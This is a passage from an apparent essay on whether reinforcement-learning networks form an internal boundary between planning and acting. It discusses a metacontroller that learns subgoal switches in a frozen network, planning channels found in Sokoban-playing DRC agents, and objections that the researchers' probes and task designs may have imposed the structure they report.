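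The researchers next removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, had to invent its own controllers and decide when to change them. It produced a code z(t) for the current controller by

z(t) = β(t)·z̃(t) + (1 − β(t))·z(t−1)

where z̃(t) is a newly proposed code and β(t) is a gate between 0 and 1. The old controller stays in place if the gate is near 0, and the new one replaces it if the gate is near 1. The metacontroller learned mainly by improving the frozen network's predictions of the next action. Its gate came to open almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoals, although nobody had marked those moments. It did have the whole recording available while it learned, including the future.

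Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a policy to choose the codes from past activations alone, rewarding it only for completing the whole sequence. The policy reached a high success rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same network did not learn the task within a million episodes, because random variation in single actions produced a success only about once in a million attempts.

Freezing the network was essential. When the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller, the gate usually opened only once, at the start, much like a single option running for the whole task. The success rate of reinforcement learning then stayed near zero. They conclude that next-action prediction had already given the frozen network a representation aligned with the subgoals.

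The comparison supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the original network selected anything. The probe read an estimate of where a recorded agent was heading. The researchers did the selecting at first, and the metacontroller and policy did it later. The finished system is a hierarchical agent with an added manager, and an investigator can run substitution tests on it. If the network had failed before anyone attached controllers, there might have been no internal choice of subgoal that could explain the failure.

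### Found or imposed

These studies are strong evidence that a boundary between planning and acting can form without a designer creating it. Training on reward produced a Sokoban network in which a plan forms, competes with alternatives and then drives the moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so the structure isn't specific to one training run. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

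A sceptic could object that the researchers partly supplied the division they reported. Bush and colleagues chose which quantities to probe for, and a probe trained to label each square with one of four directions or "never" always outputs one of those five labels. Kobayashi and colleagues built their tasks out of subgoals and recorded agents that pursued them one at a time. Their metacontroller has a gate designed for switching and a penalty that limits how much information its codes carry. It would still output controllers and switching times if the recordings had no subgoal structure.

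The objection is weaker for the path channels, because researchers can read those without training a probe, and for the weight change, because it made the network solve levels it had failed. Researchers could check the metacontroller by training it the same way on a network with random weights. If its gate still opened at the right moments, the pattern would come from the recordings and the metacontroller, and would be little evidence of what the original network had learned.

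The choice of networks and tasks may also favour finding a boundary. DRC stores numbers for each square of the board, which makes it easy to lay out a route square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a transformer or another design, or a network for another game, might learn a different algorithm. Sokoban also punishes moving without a plan, while many tasks don't. A network that keeps a pole upright by pushing against the tilt needs no intermediate targets. If it drops the pole, an investigator would learn more by testing which tilts and speeds it can recover from than by looking for a wrong subgoal.

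A single network may have a boundary for some decisions but not for others. In DRC, an investigator can find the planned route of a box, change it and watch the agent follow the new route. An agent that pushes the right box along a bad route can therefore be diagnosed in much the same way as a hierarchical agent. Nobody yet knows where in the network to look for the error when the agent starts with the wrong box.
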